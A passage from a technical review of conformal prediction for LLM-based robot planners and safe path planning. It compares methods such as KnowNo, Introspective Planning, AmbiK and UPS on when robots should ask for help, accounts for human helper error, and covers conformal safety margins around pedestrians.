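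Finally, suppose the person says "Open the olives". The instruction is clear and the planner understands it, but the gripper can't turn the lid. A planner might split its confidence between twisting the lid and prising it off, and neither would work. The robot should decline or get someone to teach it.

In each of these scenes, the top two options might have confidences of 0.45 and 0.40, with the bar at 0.21. The prediction set depends only on the confidences and the bar, so a designer can't tell the cause from its size. The designer can find out during development by giving several people the same scene and instruction. If they all choose the ceramic bowl, the planner lacks knowledge. If they say they would ask, the instruction is ambiguous. The designer has to run the action to check for a missing skill.

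Some instructions, such as "Clean this table thoroughly", do not fit neatly into any of these cases. This one has a single meaning but no clear finishing point, which Sun and colleagues call vagueness. They note that KnowNo handles ambiguity and uncertainty together but does not address vagueness.

A planner could also compute a separate signal for each cause. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) introduces CURE, which estimates how clear the task is, how familiar it is and how likely the plan is to succeed. Small neural networks estimate clarity and success from the language model's internal features. To estimate familiarity, CURE trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on known tasks. Poor imitation on a new task suggests that the task is unfamiliar. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026)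 also replaces the single score with separate signals, which cover ambiguity, hallucination and semantic conflict.

More recent language models still respond to some causes of doubt and not others. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 state how likely each of 24 puzzle pieces was to be the one a person had described. As the descriptions went from over-specified to vague, the entropy of these beliefs rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, roughly equivalent to going from 4 equally likely pieces to 16. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed the stated uncertainty. The models asked for clarification on only 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of turns with images.

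### Give the planner reasoned examples

Introspective Planning, a method from Liang and colleagues, gives the planner some of the knowledge it lacks by showing it how to reason about similar tasks. Any remaining doubt is then more likely to come from ambiguity in the instruction. The team first builds a knowledge base.

1. For each training task, a person marks which actions are valid.
2. A language model writes candidate actions for the task. It then sees the valid ones and explains why they are valid.
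3. The software stores the task and explanation under an embedding of the instruction, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

When a new instruction arrives, the software retrieves the three tasks with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The language model generates options for the new task and reasoning about each one. In the direct version of the planner, the model then lists the options it labels plausible. The conformal version builds a prediction set as KnowNo does, but with that reasoning in the prompt.

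Calibration follows the same steps on 400 scenes. None of these can be in the knowledge base, or the software could retrieve a calibration scene's own answer.

In tests with GPT-3.5, a knowledge base of about 100 entries was enough for the ordinary kitchen tasks, and performance improved little beyond 200 entries even on tasks with more hazards. Because of the extra reasoning, the direct version cost $9.80 on the ordinary kitchen tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo.

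### Needless questions and unaided mistakes

A robot can ask for help at the wrong moment, or ask the wrong question. If someone asks for "the soda" and the prediction set contains a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the robot is right to ask, but it shouldn't offer the apple as an option. Neither the success rate nor the help rate measures this mistake, so Liang and colleagues added several metrics.

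- The overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the planner is uncertain and asks.
- The overstep rate is the share of wrong choices among the tasks in which the planner is certain.
- The exact set rate is the share of tasks in which the set contains every valid option and nothing else.
- The unsafe contamination rate is the share of sets that include a potentially unsafe option.

The table gives results in per cent for 200 kitchen tasks with added hazards. The model was a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, and the conformal methods had a target of 85 per cent. Prompt Set, one of the methods originally compared with KnowNo, uses neither calibration nor retrieved examples.

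| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct | Prompt Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 |
| Help | 77.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| Overask | 51.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Overstep | 35.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Exact set | 37.5 | 58.0 | 93.0 | 73.5 |
| Unsafe contamination | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The conformal version of Introspective Planning asked far fewer needless questions than KnowNo. The published rates imply that 78 of the 200 tasks were unambiguous, and that KnowNo asked questions in roughly 40 of those tasks and the conformal version in roughly 5.

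The lower overstep rate does not mean fewer mistakes overall, because it counts only the tasks in which the planner is certain. KnowNo was certain in 22.5 per cent of tasks and wrong in 35.3 per cent of those, or about 8 per cent of all tasks. The conformal version acted alone more often. It was certain in 37 per cent of tasks and wrong in 21.6 per cent of those, which is also about 8 per cent of all tasks.

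With the older GPT-3.5, the conformal version did make more wrong unaided choices, about 15 in 200 tasks compared with about 3 for KnowNo. KnowNo had fewer chances to make them because it asked for help in 94 per cent of tasks, while the conformal version asked in 71.5 per cent. The two planners had almost the same success rate (84.5 per cent for KnowNo and 85 for the conformal version) and similar overstep rates (27.3 and 26.3 per cent).

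The direct version did best on every measure of quality, but it has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues consider the gap between their two versions a major limitation. Part of the gap comes from the 85 per cent target, which sets a threshold that excludes some correct options even if the planner could have kept nearly all of them.

Calibration also treats the options as mutually exclusive, although an ambiguous request has several valid ones. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on sets of options instead, asking the model whether each set contained exactly the valid ones. The results were very conservative, and the method is laborious because five options make 31 non-empty sets.

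The human labels in the knowledge base appear to matter. In Retrieval-Q-CoT, a similar method, the model writes the explanations without seeing the valid actions. Its overstep rate with GPT-4 Turbo was 26.1 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for the direct version. Some of its stored explanations were wrong, and the planner copied their reasoning.

Liang and colleagues say their method can't distinguish between types of uncertainty, and warn that using it in safety-critical systems could lead to unsafe behaviour. If no stored example mentions melamine, for instance, the robot may still ask about the soup bowl as though the choice were a matter of taste. In their survey, Lin and colleagues credit the method with separating ambiguity from difficulty, which is more than Liang and colleagues claim.

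### Paired kitchen tasks

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks for testing whether a planner notices ambiguity. The two tasks in a pair share a kitchen and differ by only a few words. In one pair, the clear task is to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous version replaces "a ceramic mug" with "a mug", though the kitchen also has a glass one.

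Each scene is a random selection from a list of more than 750 foods and kitchen items, with about 23 objects on average. The language model Mistral wrote the clear tasks, and ChatGPT rewrote each one to be ambiguous and added a clarifying question and answer. Three people checked the results and agreed on more than 95 per cent of them.

The dataset sorts the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know. Preference tasks (42 per cent of the pairs) depend on what the user likes, so the robot should ask. Common-sense tasks (42.5 per cent) and safety tasks (15.5 per cent) have an answer that people would expect a helper to know, such as using a toaster for toast, so the robot should usually act without asking. Ivanova and colleagues are more forgiving of safety questions with obvious answers.

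They tested three conformal methods with a target of 80 per cent, using 100 examples for calibration and 800 for testing. The methods were KnowNo; LAP, which multiplies each option's score by estimates of whether the action is possible and safe; and LofreeCP, by Su and colleagues, which counts repeated answers. All four language models are now obsolete. Each cell shows the help rate in per cent, first for preference tasks and then for clear ones.

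| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 56 / 58 | 50 / 52 |
| LAP | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 8 |
| LofreeCP | 24 / 34 | 18 / 22 | 99 / 100 | 77 / 75 |

A good method would ask for help often when the task is ambiguous and rarely when it is clear. The largest difference in that direction is two percentage points, for LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B. LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 asked more often when the task was clear than when it was ambiguous.

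Poor detection of ambiguity may not explain all of this. With GPT-4, KnowNo's sets for clear tasks contained only 9 per cent of the keywords that described what the user wanted. That is hard to reconcile with a target of 80 per cent and suggests another problem, such as the right action missing from the options. Some of the figures also conflict. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo never had more than one option left, yet the paper reports that the ambiguous task had the larger set in 27 per cent of pairs, which would require at least two options under the paper's definition.

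Calibration may also have led to fewer questions. For preference tasks, Ivanova and colleagues counted every item on the shortlist as correct during calibration, so either mug was acceptable, but in the test only the user's choice counted. If the score came from the correct option with the highest confidence, as in KnowNo, calibration did not require a threshold that kept both mugs in the set.

Their version of KnowNo did work on KnowNo's own tasks, with a success rate of 79 per cent and a help rate of 85 per cent. The drop on AmbiK is therefore probably due in part to its longer tasks and fuller kitchens.

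People may also disagree about when a robot should ask. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) reused AmbiK's preference tasks but dropped 55 pairs that offered a choice between interchangeable items differing only in material or size. Derner judged the ambiguous versions of these pairs blind, and would have carried out 45, asked about 9 and declined 1. These are one person's answers, but they suggest that many people wouldn't want a question about the mug.

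### Act, ask or learn

KnowNo assumes that the arm can carry out whatever the planner chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption by building the options from movements that the robot's policy proposes.

Their system, UPS, draws ten possible movements from the policy. For each one, a neural network called a world model predicts what the cameras would see. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". UPS merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". A second vision-language model, the verifier, then gives each option a probability, and UPS uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep.

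- If one movement is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, the robot asks the user what they meant, updates the instruction and checks again.
- If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks a person to correct its movement by remote control, and the team uses the corrections to train the policy.

UPS calibrates the policy and the verifier together. Like KnowNo's multi-step method, it uses whole episodes, but it scores them more strictly. KnowNo bases a step's score on the acceptable option with the highest confidence, while UPS uses the one with the lowest. Suppose the user says "Move the cup to a bin", and the verifier gives the left bin 0.55, the right bin 0.30 and "none" 0.15. KnowNo would score this step at 0.45 (1 − 0.55) and UPS at 0.70 (1 − 0.30). The higher score lowers the confidence threshold enough to keep both bins, so the robot asks instead of guessing.

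The verifier also has to consider what the user might want that the policy can't do. UPS asks it first for the possible intentions θ behind an instruction L, and then for the probability of each option y under each intention:

p(y | outcomes, L) = Σ_θ p(y | outcomes, θ) × p(θ | L).

Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A verifier asked directly tends to pick the right-hand hole. With the formula, it might give an 80 per cent chance that the user is right-handed and a 20 per cent chance that they are left-handed, so the right-hand hole gets about 0.8 and "none of the above" about 0.2. If the bar is 0.15, both options clear it and the robot asks the user. If the user says "left", only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot requests training.

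Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a simulated arm that put a nut on a peg, and on a real arm that either placed a cup in one of two bins or inserted a table leg into a hole. They calibrated on 80 scenes, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85 per cent. When they told the verifier to reason step by step, the robot asked a question nearly every time. The formula gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions in all three tasks.

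The table shows how often the real arm succeeded with the cup. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes the rate by five percentage points. Forewarn is an earlier system that chooses among proposed movements in a similar way but without calibration.

| System | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% |
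| UPS with questions and retraining | 90% | 80% |

When instructions were ambiguous, UPS correctly stopped for help in a quarter of trials before retraining and in none afterwards. Wrong movements rose from two trials to four, but these numbers are too small to tell whether retraining had made the robot overconfident. The retrained system fell slightly short of the 85 per cent target in simulation and with the table leg.

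UPS also needed less human correction than two methods that do not ask the user questions. In the cup task, people intervened for 6 per cent of the steps with UPS, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. In simulation, the figures were 5.8, 20 and 27 per cent. Each spoken question counts as one step in these figures, however long the user takes to answer.

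The UPS theorem guarantees only that the set contains every correct option. Yuan and colleagues say it ensures that UPS either acts correctly or picks the right kind of help in 85 per cent of scenes. But a verifier that kept every option would satisfy the theorem, and the robot would then never request training. The evidence that UPS picks the right kind of help comes from the experiments.

The guarantee also assumes that the world model and the descriptions are accurate. Even then, "none of the above" doesn't prove that the robot lacks the skill. If the policy puts the cup in the left bin one time in ten, all ten proposed movements will miss that bin about 35 per cent of the time. UPS also can't distinguish an ambiguous instruction from a gap in the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier can't determine which bin is for dirty cups, both bins stay in the set and the robot asks.

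### What the robot could have known

There may be no fixed line between an ambiguous instruction and a planner that lacks information. "Put the cup on the table" is ambiguous in a kitchen with two cups, but not if the person has just said "Bring me the ceramic cup". If the software discards earlier requests, the robot's uncertainty comes from a design choice as much as from the user's words. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites formal work in which the line between missing knowledge and irreducible uncertainty likewise depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

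The distinction between an ambiguous instruction and a planner's lack of knowledge can also change during a conversation. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that uncertainty from an unclear request looks irreducible until the agent can ask about it. Conversely, what looks like missing knowledge may turn out to be irreducible if more information doesn't help. The paper treats missing details in a request as a separate category, underspecification, which the agent can reduce by asking.

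In AmbiK, Ivanova and colleagues avoid the problem by using tasks with no earlier conversation, so "the cup" is always ambiguous if there are two cups. This allows a fair comparison of methods, but the labels may be wrong for a robot that remembers its user.

Another reply is to classify doubt by what would resolve it. If the robot is unsure which cup the user means, it can search its record of earlier requests, then look around, and ask the user only if two cups still fit. It doesn't need to decide first whether the instruction was ambiguous. Sun and colleagues similarly derive the robot's next action from the source of the problem. This approach works as long as checking takes little time or effort and the robot can recognise when a check has failed.

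Memory complicates calibration. A robot that has served someone for three months has more context than it had on its first day, so its confidence scores will differ even for the same instruction in the same kitchen. The designer has to calibrate with as much history as the robot will have in use, and recalibrate as that history grows.

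## Account for the person who answers

KnowNo's success guarantee assumes a helper who never fails. Ren and colleagues state this assumption and leave human error to future work. Their proof requires the helper to do all of the following.

- Be there when the robot asks, and answer.
- Know the goal. A visitor may not know which drawer the owner uses for sodas.
- Understand the options well enough to tell them apart.
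- Pick the right option whenever it is in the prediction set.
- Name the right action when the correct choice is "an option not listed here".
- Stop the robot when the right option is missing from the set.

### The guarantee with a fallible helper

With a fallible helper, a plan can go wrong in two ways. Either the set misses the right option, or the robot asks and the helper errs. By the union bound,

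P(correct plan) ≥ 1 − ε − P(robot asks and helper errs) = 1 − ε − h × e,

where h is the help rate and e is the share of questions that the helper gets wrong. An unanswered question counts as an error. The bound holds even if the helper's mistakes fall in the same scenes as the planner's.

In the kitchen test, the target was 0.85 and the help rate was 0.67. If the helper gets 5 per cent of questions wrong, the guarantee falls to 0.85 − 0.67 × 0.05, or about 82 per cent. The toy-food task had a target of 0.75 and three steps, with help at 58 per cent of steps, or 1.74 questions per episode. With the same helper, the chance of at least one wrong answer is at most 1.74 × 0.05 = 0.087, so the guarantee falls to about 66 per cent. The guarantee falls further in long missions because the robots ask more questions. The robot teams described earlier would ask about five questions in a mission with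 60 decisions, and the same helper would cut a 95 per cent guarantee to about 71 per cent.

A stricter threshold can make up for some of this, but it also makes the robot ask more. When e is 5 per cent, an extra percentage point of coverage is worth having if it raises the help rate by less than 20 points. When e is 20 per cent, the limit is 5 points, and once the robot asks in more than 75 per cent of scenes, even perfect coverage can't support an 85 per cent guarantee.

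### Silent errors and halts

KnowNo's guarantee doesn't distinguish silent errors, in which the robot carries out a wrong option without asking, from questions that leave out the right option, where an alert person can still stop the robot. The published kitchen averages don't either. Thirteen per cent of KnowNo's plans failed, and the robot acted without help in 33 per cent of scenes, so anywhere from none to 39 per cent of its unaided actions were wrong, depending on how many failures were silent. In tests by Liang and colleagues on kitchen tasks with added hazards, KnowNo's set of options left out what the user wanted in 31 of 200 tasks. The published rates imply about 16 wrong unaided choices, so roughly half the misses were silent.

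Even when the robot asks for help, the person may not stop it from making a mistake. Suppose it asks, "Should I put the metal bowl in the microwave or in the recycling bin?" Someone distracted by a phone call may well say "microwave". This scene already counts as a failure under the guarantee, but the microwave is still ruined. A more attentive person would say "No, the plastic one", and the task would succeed.

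A designer can limit silent errors directly with a second calibration. Suppose the robot always keeps its top option and asks whenever the second option also clears the bar. It then makes a silent error exactly when the top option is wrong and the second option's confidence, p₂, is below the bar. So we give each calibration scene the score

s = 1 − p₂ if the top option is wrong, and s = 0 if it is right.

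The usual ranking gives a threshold that keeps silent errors below any chosen rate on average. With 400 scenes and a limit of 2 per cent, the threshold is the 393rd smallest score. The robot then uses the lower of its two bars, which preserves both guarantees but makes it ask more questions. The limit on silent errors doesn't depend on the helper, because it covers only the scenes in which the robot doesn't ask.

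### How people use prediction sets

A helper error rate of 5 per cent may be far too optimistic. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, judged the emotion in Reddit comments, or said what type of thing a name referred to. Some had no assistance, some saw a model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The top-three lists and the conformal sets had the same coverage. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the top three answers, but not consistently faster.

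High coverage did not guarantee correct answers, though. In the emotion task, the conformal sets contained the right label 91.8 per cent of the time, but participants chose it only 59.1 per cent of the time. In at least 32 per cent of cases, the person was offered the right answer and picked another. The model's own top answer was right 67.2 per cent of the time, so handing the decision to a person reduced accuracy. Most people find it easier to say which bowl they want than to judge a stranger's mood. But whether a bowl is safe to microwave is a question of fact, which the planner may answer more accurately than the person.

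A robot's helper also gets harder questions than these participants did, because the robot acts alone when the set has one option and asks only about the rest. Participants were most accurate when the set had a single answer, and even those without assistance did worse on examples that produced large sets. Overall accuracy in such experiments will therefore tend to overstate how well a robot's helper does.

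Participants picked an answer from the conformal set 95, 92 and 99 per cent of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94, 92 and 98 per cent. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may help people see when to trust a set. I am cautious about that, because the rates don't show whether people rejected the sets that left out the correct answer. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people did worse with the sets than without them.

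*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people should be able to choose a label outside the prediction set. Its 2,751 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. One version of the system made them choose from the set, and the other also let them select "Other" and give a different label. Forced choice led to higher accuracy across the useful range of thresholds, even though it guarantees an error whenever the right label is missing. When the set included the right label, people also did better with smaller sets, except on easy images.

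I don't think this is a reason to remove "an option not listed here" from a robot's question. The participants were right 76 per cent of the time on their own, compared with 84.8 per cent for the classifier, so they were often wrong to overrule the list. But someone who wants the plastic bowl knows that they want it, so forced choice makes more sense for questions of fact than for questions about what a person wants.

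Forcing a person to choose from a prediction set can cause counterfactual harm, which means the person would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong because of the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. They assume that a person who picks the right answer from a large set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Harm then occurs exactly when the person was right alone and the set lacks the right answer, so recorded answers from people working without the system are enough to count it.

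No experiment can verify that assumption, because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. A weaker version, about average success rates only, can be tested, but it gives a range for the harm rate instead of a single value. Suppose that in 400 recorded scenes, the person was right alone in 380, and the set lacked the right answer in 40 of those 380. In 15 other scenes, the person was wrong alone and the set contained the right answer. The harm rate is then between 40/400 and 55/400, or 10 to about 14 per cent.

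Straitouri and colleagues limit harm with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of average loss. Under the stronger assumption, the designer loosens the threshold until (number of harmed cases + 1)/(N + 1) is below the limit. With 400 scenes and a 5 per cent limit, this allows up to 19 harmed cases. Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between average accuracy and limiting harm in data from two studies of human subjects.

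The best way for a person to use a prediction set is also not well defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A set of two options looks the same whether the planner's confidences in them are 0.44 and 0.41 or 0.70 and 0.22. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's ranking and confidences from participants, so their trial can't show whether a robot should share them.

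### Questions that are easy to answer

A robot can reduce helper error by asking better questions. In the toy-food task, for example, the prediction set might contain "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate". Ren and colleagues suggest asking "Do you like peanut butter or not?", which doesn't require the person to know what the plates mean. For the kitchen robot, a language model wrote the question from the prediction set. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this rewording. If the language model leaves out an option or misreads the reply, the task can fail even though the set contained the correct option.

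Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose a single visual attribute to ask about. A vision-language model lists the candidate objects with their colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The software then calculates how much an answer about each attribute a would reduce the uncertainty over the candidates C:

IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a),

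where H is entropy and all candidates start out equally likely. The software asks about the attribute with the highest gain. If several tie, it picks the one that people find easiest to recall, based on a survey of 1,200 people who looked at an object, closed the image and ranked its attributes.

In a test on 120 scenes photographed on a university campus, crowdsourced participants answered questions such as "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" The system found the right object after one question 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.4 per cent when the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote questions freely and 73.7 per cent when the model itself chose which attribute to ask about. Participants also rated the system's questions the easiest to answer.

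If KnowNo's kitchen questions failed at the same rates, its guarantee would be about 77 per cent with the attribute method and 71 per cent with free questions. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the model may have caused some of the failures by misreading the answer. The test also left out objects that the model had failed to detect, and it did not use a robot.

The robot considers ease of recall only when questions tie on information gain. Suppose four cups are red, red, blue and white, each made of a different material. Asking about colour gains 1.5 bits and asking about material gains 2, so the robot asks about material. In the survey, colour ranked as the easiest attribute for cups and material as the second hardest. Someone who can't tell melamine from ceramic would do better with the colour question, even if the robot sometimes has to ask a second one.

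*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses the person's history to choose what to suggest. The system records which tasks a user does alone and which they give to the robot, and learns from the physical and mental demands of each. After a vague request, it multiplies each candidate task's relevance by the estimated chance that the user would want help with it. It then suggests the highest-scoring tasks as direct questions, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?", and can add a reason. A yes-or-no question is easy to answer, but it shows the person less of the prediction set. If the robot stops after the first "no", the coverage guarantee for the full set no longer applies to the task, because the robot may not have suggested the right option.

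### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the threshold on real answers | Many answers, some at poor thresholds | People sorting photographs |
| Subtract a helper error rate | A checked sample of answers and a weaker promise | None by Ren and colleagues, who assume correct answers |
| Limit counterfactual harm | Recorded unaided answers and some accuracy | Recorded human answers, no robot |
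| Ask about one easy attribute | A survey and reliable attribute detection | Crowdsourced answers about photographs |
| Suggest tasks from the user's history | Continual observation of the user | Experiments on home and reception-desk assistance |
| Confirm risky actions | More questions and a way to recognise risk | Not part of KnowNo's tests |

To tune the threshold, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested different values with people and kept the ones that led to the most correct answers. Their 120 calibration images allowed 120 possible thresholds. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from a smaller set that includes it, so one answer gives information about many thresholds. About seven answers can then cover all 120. Their method found a better threshold than an earlier one that used a simplified mathematical model of the helper, so tuning on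 a simulated person may give a worse threshold.

The method aims for the highest average accuracy and doesn't guarantee a particular success rate. To guarantee one, a team can fix the threshold and then run 400 fresh episodes with the people who will use the robot. If at most 43 episodes fail, the binomial calculation used for KnowNo's threshold would support an 85 per cent success rate at δ = 0.01. Wrong answers, silent errors and dropped objects would all count as failures. Running 400 real episodes takes a lot of work, and the team would have to repeat them whenever the planner changes.

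Subtracting a helper error rate takes less data, but a small sample leaves that rate very uncertain. If a helper gets 10 of 200 questions wrong, the true error rate could be nearly 10 per cent at the same δ. With KnowNo's kitchen help rate, the guarantee would be about 78 per cent instead of 82. The total chance of an unlucky sample would also rise to 2 per cent.

Confirming risky actions is likely to add fewer requests for help. About one in seven of KnowNo's kitchen scenes had an instruction that invited an unsafe action. If the robot acts alone in a third of those, asking for confirmation would add about five percentage points to the help rate. The person could catch a silent error before it did damage. But the robot has to recognise the risk, and a rule against metal in the microwave won't prevent an accident if the object detector has missed the metal bowl.

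A hard limit of one question per episode might keep the person from getting tired of answering, but the success guarantee would no longer hold. In the toy-food task, if the need for help were independent across the three steps, the robot would need more than one answer in about 62 per cent of episodes, and it would have to guess or give up in all of those.

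## Plan a path around pedestrians and vehicles

In the first pedestrian example, the robot drew a disc of radius 0.74 metres around a single forecast of where the pedestrian would be one second later. A robot crossing a lobby needs a forecast for every moment of the crossing, and each forecast needs its own margin because forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) built these margins into model predictive control (MPC) in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. An MPC controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again.

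### From recorded paths to a plan

1. The designer records many scenes of people moving about and splits them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. A forecaster learns from the training set. At time t, it predicts where each person will be at every later step τ. We write this forecast as Ŷ_τ|t and the true position as Y_τ.
3. In each calibration scene, the software measures the distance between forecast and true position for every pair of t and τ. If there are several people in the scene, it keeps the largest distance.
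4. For each pair, the software ranks these errors and takes the conformal threshold C_τ|t as the radius of a disc. It uses a failure level of ε/T, where T is the number of steps in a run.
5. At each step of a real run, the controller looks for the cheapest sequence of movements that keeps the robot clear of every disc for the next H steps. It carries out the first movement, observes everyone's new position and plans again.

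The method works with any forecaster. Lindemann and colleagues used a neural network that forecasts everyone in the scene together. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans for a robot that balances on a ball, uses a much simpler forecaster that predicts each obstacle will keep its recent velocity. *Safe-Ballbot* then enlarges the forecast obstacle by a conformal radius at every step.

A function c(x, y) expresses what counts as safe for a robot at x and a person at y. For a clearance of half a metre, c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5, which is zero or more when the robot is far enough away. The function also has to be Lipschitz, meaning that it can't change by more than L when the person moves by one metre. Here L is 1. The controller then requires

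c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ|t) ≥ L × C_τ|t.

With a radius of 0.74 metres, for example, the robot has to stay 1.24 metres from the forecast position.

### Two safety theorems

If the person is inside the disc, the true clearance is safe:

c(x_τ, Y_τ) ≥ c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ|t) − L‖Y_τ − Ŷ_τ|t‖ ≥ L × C_τ|t − L × C_τ|t = 0.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz property, and the second from the controller's constraint and coverage. We still need to show that people stay inside all the relevant discs.

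In open-loop control, the robot makes one plan at time zero and follows it to the end, so its safety depends only on the T discs drawn at time zero. Each disc fails with probability at most ε/T, so by the union bound the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. However, the controller must find a plan for the entire run at the start, when the discs for the last steps are largest.

In closed-loop control, the robot replans at every step and carries out only the first movement of each plan. The proof therefore needs only the disc for the next step, which the robot redraws each time, so there are again T discs and the guarantee is still 1 − ε. In a 20-step run, a controller that always plans to the end draws 210 discs for each person, but the proof uses only 20 of them. The others are there to keep the robot from heading somewhere it can't safely leave, and they could be smaller without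 weakening the theorem.

Both theorems assume that the robot does not change how people move. The closed-loop theorem also assumes that the controller finds a plan at every step. Its proof shows a probability of at most ε that the controller finds a plan at every step and the robot still gets too close to someone. If ε is 0.05 and the controller finds a plan at every step in only 80 per cent of runs, up to 6.25 per cent of those runs could be unsafe (0.05/0.80), and the theorem gives no guarantee for the other 20 per cent.

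The guarantee applies only at the time steps. A car that drives at 5 metres per second and plans twice a second covers 2.5 metres between time steps. To account for this movement, the designer can increase the safety margin by half the distance that the car and a pedestrian could close in that time. For someone walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second, the increase is about 1.6 metres.

### Long runs need many recordings

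Dividing ε among the steps makes the radius of each disc depend on very rare errors. For a 95 per cent guarantee over 20 steps, each step can fail with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the designer needs at least 399 calibration scenes for a finite radius.

| Steps in the run | Failure probability per step | Minimum calibration scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 30 | 0.00167 | 599 |
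| 60 | 0.00083 | 1,199 |

With the minimum number of scenes, each step's radius is the largest error recorded at that step, so one pedestrian who suddenly turned round can set the margin for every future run. These figures are for the marginal guarantee. A dataset-conditional guarantee over 20 steps, with δ = 0.01 shared equally among them, needs at least about 3,040 scenes.

### Simulated pedestrians and a simulated junction

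In the first experiment, a small robot moved among three pedestrians from ORCA, a crowd simulator. Each run lasted 2.5 seconds, divided into 20 steps. Lindemann and colleagues trained the forecaster on 2,000 scenes, calibrated on another 2,000 and tested on 500, aiming for 95 per cent coverage. In 498 of the 500 test scenes, all the pedestrians stayed inside the discs drawn at time zero for all 20 steps. This coverage of 99.6 per cent was well above the target, so the discs were larger than necessary.

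Replanning made the robot's route more direct. The sum of squared speeds, a rough measure of distance travelled, averaged 414 over the test scenes for the open-loop controller and 367.1 for the closed-loop one, about 11 per cent less.

The second experiment put a car at a junction with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. It used 1,000 training scenes, 1,500 calibration scenes and 100 test runs of 30 seconds each. The car planned twice a second, looking five seconds ahead. An open-loop plan for the full 30 seconds was impossible. The closed-loop car broke the safety constraint in one of the 100 runs.

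Lindemann and colleagues present this as confirmation of the closed-loop theorem, but the controller departed from the theorem in several ways. The run had 60 steps, but they divided ε by only 30 because calibration data was limited. By the union bound, that supports a 90 per cent guarantee for the full run, not 95. Their 1,500 scenes were enough to divide ε by 60, but every radius would then have been the largest recorded error.

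They also found that the radius for a given look-ahead was similar whenever the forecast was made, so they used the smallest one for every forecast. This guarantees the promised coverage only for forecasts made at the time for which that radius was calibrated, whereas the largest radius would have guaranteed it for all of them. The smaller discs were still big enough in the tests. The one-step discs contained the pedestrians 99.985 per cent of the time, above the required 99.83 per cent.

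The last departure was to add slack to the safety constraint, which lets the car enter a disc when it has no other option. They added it because the simulated car didn't move exactly as the controller's model predicted. With slack, the controller always has a plan, but the plan may violate the inequality the proof depends on.

The 100 runs still test the controller directly, departures included. One violation in 100 rules out a true violation rate above about 6.5 per cent at δ = 0.01. This is encouraging but does not establish the 5 per cent in the theorem.

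### One score for the whole trajectory

Forecast errors cluster, as planning errors do: a pedestrian who turns off towards a doorway will be far from the forecast at every later step. The weighted episode score for household tasks therefore helps here too. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each recorded trajectory a single score,

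R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the forecast error at step t and α_t is a weight. Calibration on these scores gives one threshold q, and the disc at step t has radius q/α_t. As with episodes, 19 calibration trajectories are enough for a 95 per cent guarantee on all the discs together.

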